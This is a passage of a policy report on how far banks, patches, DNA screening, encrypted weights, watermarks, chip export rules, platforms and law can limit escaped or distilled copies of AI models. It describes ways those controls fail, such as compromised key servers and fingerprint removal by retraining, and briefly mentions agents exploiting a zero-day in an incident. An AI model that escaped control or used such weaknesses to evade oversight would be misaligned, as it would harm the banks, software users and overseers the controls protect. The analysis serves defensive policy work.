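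They mainly intend the enclaves for a company whose most valuable models do research internally, so no outside customers would be waiting for answers. To save capacity, they suggest removing the model's reasoning from each response before it leaves the enclave. Anyone collecting responses outside would then not get the reasoning either, but the final answers would still have to leave the enclave for the researchers to use them.

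## What still limits a copy after it has escaped

Most harmful acts need something that a copy's owner does not control, such as a bank account, a flaw in someone's software or a large number of chips. The people who control those things can still refuse, but each can stop only some uses of the copy, and many will not know it exists.

### A payment that the bank has not authorised

Suppose an escaped copy runs as an agent on a fraudster's computer and proposes to move $5,000 out of a stranger's account. The fraudster hasn't installed a permission check, so the harness sends the request to the bank.

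A bank treats a payment request from an escaped copy like any other. If the copy lacks valid credentials for the account, the bank rejects the payment. If the copy has stolen a password, the bank may still ask the account holder to confirm the payment by phone, or hold it because the recipient is unusual. The bank doesn't need to know whether a model sent the request, or which one, so these checks work equally well against a leaked copy, a reproduced copy and a human thief.

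A bank's payment checks fail against an escaped copy in the same ways they fail against human thieves. If the copy's message persuades the account holder to approve a payment, the bank receives a genuine authorisation and pays.

The bank's refusal applies to every caller but protects only the bank's own accounts. Suppose 10 of the 40 forbidden calls at site B in the earlier thought experiment were payment requests to this bank. The bank could refuse those 10, but the other 30 would go to other systems, and each would succeed unless that system's owner had a separate check. The developer's runtime covered only the model behind it, but it could refuse all kinds of calls from that model, so making up for its loss would take a great many separate controls.

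### Software patches and DNA orders

An attacker who finds a flaw in the bank's software may be able to avoid its checks altogether. A patch changes the program to remove the flaw. The Indian Express (2026) reported that after the break-in at Hugging Face, that company and OpenAI told an outside software maker about a zero-day (a flaw the maker did not yet know about) that the agents had exploited. Once a customer installs the patch, no attacker can use that flaw against them, including any model copy made later.

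Patching requires the software's maker to write a patch and every customer to install it. Customers who delay may be worse off than before the patch came out, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A patch also removes only one flaw, and a model good at finding flaws may find another. Defenders therefore benefit most if they can search their software with a strong model before attackers have one as good, and a leak shortens the time they have to do this.

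DNA suppliers can apply a similar control to some biological threats. A copy can give dangerous biological advice without anyone's permission, but its user may then have to buy made-to-order DNA. The supplier can check who the customer is, compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and refuse the order, whether a person or an escaped copy designed the sequence. However, some suppliers may not screen their orders, and the comparison may miss an unfamiliar dangerous sequence. Screening also does nothing about weapons that don't require made-to-order DNA.

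### Tying the weights to approved chips

All of these controls leave the copy itself free to run. A developer can try to prevent even that by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved machines. A typical design works like this:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. Before a chip loads the model, it computes a hash of the software that is about to run. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of the software.
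3. The chip signs the hash with a secret that its manufacturer built into it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If both are in order, it sends the key in a form that only this chip can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which other programs on the machine cannot read.

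A thief who copies only the encrypted file cannot run it, because guessing a 256-bit key would mean searching about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. The approved software can also include the developer's filters, so anyone who runs the model on an approved machine has to run the filters too. This is the most direct way to make premise 3 false, since whoever holds the file could no longer choose the runtime.

The protection lasts only as long as the keys and the chips stay secure. An insider could add other software to the approved list, or a flaw in the approved software could leak the decrypted weights. Researchers have also extracted secrets from protected processors they had physical access to, and a thief who takes a whole machine has plenty of time to try. A single success gives the thief an ordinary file that runs anywhere. If a developer ships a model to 100 sites and each has a 1% chance per year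 of losing the readable weights, the chance that at least one site loses them within a year is about 63%.

Weight encryption and a key server do not limit a reproduced copy, because the teacher's developer never had a chance to encrypt the copy's weights. The key server would help the copier a little, since it keeps the teacher running for paying customers and the copier can be one of them.

### Marks that show where a copy came from

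A developer may at least be able to prove where a copy came from by watermarking its model's text, which means adding a statistical pattern to it. For example, the developer's software could use a secret key at each token to split the vocabulary into two halves and slightly favour one. Readers wouldn't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text might pick up some of the preference.

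Suppose that text from an unrelated model takes half its tokens from the favoured halves, and that text from a suspected student takes 52%. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, the student's text would contain 5,200 favoured tokens instead of the expected 5,000. If the tokens are independent, the standard deviation is 50, so the student's count is four standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce a count at least that high about once in 30,000 samples. In a sample of only 100 tokens, a 52% share would not be evidence of copying, because 52 is only two above the expected 50 and the standard deviation is 5.

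A fingerprint is a behaviour that identifies a model. A developer could train a model to give an odd answer to a secret question, and later ask a suspected leaked copy the same question. Whoever holds the copy might remove the fingerprint by retraining it, or refuse to let the developer question it.

Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk looked for fingerprints that nobody had planted. According to The Indian Express, they asked several open-weight models 90 questions and gave them the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning. For certain prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued in words strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude's reasoning.

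The contrast with the other two models makes coincidence less likely, but the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi might have learned the phrases from text that someone else had collected and published. Even a perfect match would only identify the teacher. It would not stop people from running K3, because Moonshot has already published the weights.

### Access to computing power

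Anyone who runs a copy needs chips, and the US government has some influence over who gets the best ones. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Guidance of 1 December gives some operators that already provide such services until 17 February 2027 to get permission (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

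BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from renting chips abroad that they could not buy. It does not mention escaped copies, but ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that even stolen or distilled models need computing power to run at scale. The rule's threshold equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which ChinaTalk considers low enough to cover large services as well as training.

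The threshold is far too high to affect a small group. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on 13 of them, or more comfortably on 16. A data centre could therefore run nearly 50 separate installations of such a model for a Chinese company without reaching the threshold. One installation would be enough for a gang that wants to attack computer systems, and the rule doesn't apply to gangs based elsewhere.

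The rule can do more to slow the training of large new models, including reproduced copies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for the restricted companies, so a go-between could not simply train a student model on a Chinese company's behalf. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and about a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. It calculates that each additional tenth of this rented power the rule blocks would delay China's most advanced computing by a little more than a month by the end of 2028.

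It is uncertain how much the rule will stop. ChinaTalk notes that it does not currently cover data centres inside the United States and exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest videos. Chinese companies have also obtained chips through intermediaries. Moonshot nevertheless seems to take the threat seriously. It expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

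Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation are likely to affect some Chinese companies sooner than limits on computing power will, because these companies use other models' answers in the later stages of training, between major releases. Limits on computing power affect the long first stage that produces a new base model, so the two measures complement each other. But ChinaTalk asks whether companies that lose access to chips will try harder to steal weights, which would let them skip the first stage.

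Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December three chip bills received the last approval they needed to join the annual defence package. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and includes provisions against remote access. Another would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Tracking can help show that a chip has reached the wrong country, but it does not identify the model running on it.

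### Removal by hosts and platforms

Many people who want a model get it from a platform such as Hugging Face, or pay a cloud company to run it. A platform can delete a leaked file to stop further downloads from its site, and can search for other uploads of the same file by comparing hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so identifying an altered copy may need a closer comparison. A reproduced copy has entirely different weights, so the platform would have to decide from other evidence whether it was a copy.

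A cloud company has more power over a copy that it hosts, because it controls the runtime. It can filter requests, keep logs and switch the model off, much as the original developer could. Someone who uses an escaped copy through such a service is therefore easier to stop than someone who runs the file at home. Neither platforms nor cloud companies can do anything about copies that people have already downloaded.

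The same applies when a company publishes a reproduced copy and others build on it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites an analysis of Chinese AI which found that capabilities taken by a few companies spread to others through open-weight releases and published designs. A government can sanction the first few companies, but it cannot easily sanction everyone who has learned from their models.

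### What Congress, the Commerce Department and the courts have done

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law specifically against distillation. The main House proposal, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from American models, along with the networks that supplied their fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names and decide whether to restrict exports to them, and the president could freeze their property. A House committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*.

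Senators introduced a similar bill, the BLADE Act, on 5 August. They sent it to the Senate Banking Committee (GovInfo, *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, 2026). It would protect closed models in particular, and PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act* lists a confidential channel for developers to share what they know with the Commerce Department. In November, lawmakers circulated some of its provisions as possible additions to the defence package (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Eastland does not name the BLADE Act among the bills that cleared.

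Other proposals are more modest. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a bill that would have a US standards agency develop voluntary practices for detecting and preventing distillation attacks. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes another that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report thefts of model weights, within 72 hours in the most serious cases. Prompt reports could give banks and software makers time to prepare for a copy they would otherwise not have heard of.

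The executive branch has so far mostly issued warnings. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to intellectual property theft (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Commerce Department officials raised the matter that month with Chinese regulators, who defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments.

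The obvious next step would be to use the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to deal with. As of October, the department had not listed any Chinese open-weight company for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). In November, it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company under scrutiny over restricted chips.

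Zhipu's record suggests that listing a company might not achieve much by itself. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) notes that the department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of a large distillation campaign in the summer of 2026. The article still recommends listing as a first step, followed by sanctions that get harsher if the companies do not stop.

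The same November rule that restricted computing power also removed an export control on weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the Biden administration had introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and BIS has formally rescinded the licence requirement. A thief would have been unlikely to apply for a licence, but the requirement could have given prosecutors another charge.

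American courts have not explicitly decided whether distillation breaks trade-secret law, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Reverse engineering usually means taking apart a finished product one has bought. Distillation is different, according to an article on Mondaq, because the developer deliberately withholds the model's learned skills and sells only controlled access to them. Copyright may not help, since the copier imitates behaviour rather than reproducing text word for word. Laws against unauthorised computer access may fit better where the copier used false credentials.

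Stealing a weights file is much closer to ordinary trade-secret theft than distillation is, so a developer would probably have a clearer case against someone who leaked one. The developer would still have to identify the culprit and find a court with jurisdiction over them. Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, thinks even a clear American ban on illicit distillation would have little effect on conduct in China.

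Developers also forbid copying in their contracts, and they can enforce this without going to court by closing accounts. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025, saying that OpenAI's use of Anthropic's coding tools broke its terms. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who downloads a student model from a public site has made no agreement with the teacher's developer.

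Nearly all of these measures target the people who make copies. They may deter the next campaign or make it more expensive, but if the Commerce Department listed Moonshot, the Kimi K3 files already on other people's computers would still work.

### How much an escape adds

The harm that people could do with an escaped copy is not all due to the escape, since they might have managed some of it with a model they already had. Marginal risk is the difference:

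marginal risk = expected harm with the escaped copy − expected harm without it

"Without it" means with everything else that is available, including open-weight models whose refusals somebody has removed, hosted models, search engines and human experts. Suppose that criminals make 100 attempts at each of three tasks, with these invented results:

| Task | Successes with the best available model | Successes with the escaped copy | Added by the escape |
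|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a reply to a fraudulent email | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| Breaking into a neglected web server | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Breaking into a well-defended network | 1 | 12 | 11 |

The escape hardly matters for the emails. It adds more successes against neglected servers than anywhere else, but the 11 additional break-ins at well-defended networks could easily do more damage, because such networks tend to protect more valuable things. A single figure for "the marginal risk of a leak" would hide these differences.

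The argument that the risk is small depends on available models catching up quickly. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have been about seven months behind the leading American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security. On some tasks the gap may already have closed. CBS News reports that Moonshot says Kimi K3 is better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, but concedes that K3 is behind the best American models overall. A leaked copy doesn't improve by itself, so its advantage over what anyone can download should shrink.

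A leaked copy can still do a lot of harm in seven months. Suppose it at first makes 10 additional serious break-ins possible each month, and this number falls steadily to zero over the seven months as open-weight models catch up. The leak would then add 35 break-ins, or 70 if catching up took 14 months.

Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term because of the new limits on computing power. China could also slow the spread of its own models. In October its government proposed export controls on several AI technologies and began to require companies to register some transfers abroad, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes. It is unclear what will count as exporting a model. Anything that holds back open-weight models makes a stolen frontier model more valuable by comparison.

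An average gap is also a poor measure of the abilities that cause most concern. Developers restrict a model because it can do something dangerous that available models cannot do, or cannot do nearly as well. Mythos and the OpenAI research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face are examples. Leaking such a model probably adds much more risk than one would expect from a general comparison of test scores.

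Reproduced copies usually start out less capable than leaked ones. Their makers can collect answers only from models they can reach, mostly those already on the market, and a model trained on those answers learns only part of what the original can do. Such a copy may still add a lot of risk if it makes a closed model's skill at attacking computers available without filters or accounts. But a single leaked copy of an unreleased model is more serious than a single reproduced copy that escapes at the same time.

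Assessing each escape by its marginal risk can also make a series of escapes look harmless. If copiers train open-weight models on the answers of closed ones, as American companies allege, earlier copying has already made the available models more capable, so each new copy adds little. Ten copies that each raise the success rate of some attack by 2 percentage points raise it by 20 points altogether, even if no single increase would have alarmed anyone. Judging the whole practice of copying requires a comparison with a world in which none of it had happened, which is much harder to estimate.

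### The dispute over open weights

CBS News counted more than 70 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, on the July letter defending open-weight models. The companies acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. Open weights also let many more people find a model's weaknesses and help fix them.

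In Hugging Face's own investigation, for example, hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the work, and an open-weight model did it instead. A full account of marginal risk should subtract such benefits from the added harm.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter a few days later. He disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Outsiders can study an open model more closely, but its developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. For skills like hacking, much depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws they find before attackers exploit them, and neither the letter nor Amodei's reply settles that.

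Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called distillation an important principle of how the open-source ecosystem works and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage, according to The Indian Express's article on the fingerprint study. He has a point, since developers routinely distil their own models and companies sell tools for doing so. A law that defined the offence loosely could cover ordinary research. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), which wants Congress to act against large-scale copying, asks for changes to the House bill for that reason.

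Anthropic and OpenAI, however, object mainly to false accounts, evasion of their controls and the extraction of reasoning they had hidden. Someone can support distillation and object to all three without contradiction. The two companies also warn that dangerous skills can pass to a student model whose developer has no obligation to restrict them. Some experiments support that warning, and it would apply even if the copier had paid for every answer.

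Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones, and Meta benefits if it can learn from its competitors' work. OpenAI, Google and Meta offer open-weight models, so the companies do not divide neatly into open and closed camps.

An escape can still do harm even if there are good reasons to publish weights. Hugging Face did not need a stolen model, because it used one that the developer had chosen to release. A developer that plans to publish a model can decide which abilities to leave out, but someone who steals a closed model may get the very abilities its developer judged too dangerous to release.

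Providers can also give defenders more access to their models without releasing the weights. After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for cyber defence. But the provider has to recognise which organisations deserve trust, and Hugging Face was added only after it had needed the help. A small hospital under attack might not have time to apply, but it could use an open-weight model immediately if its staff had one ready.
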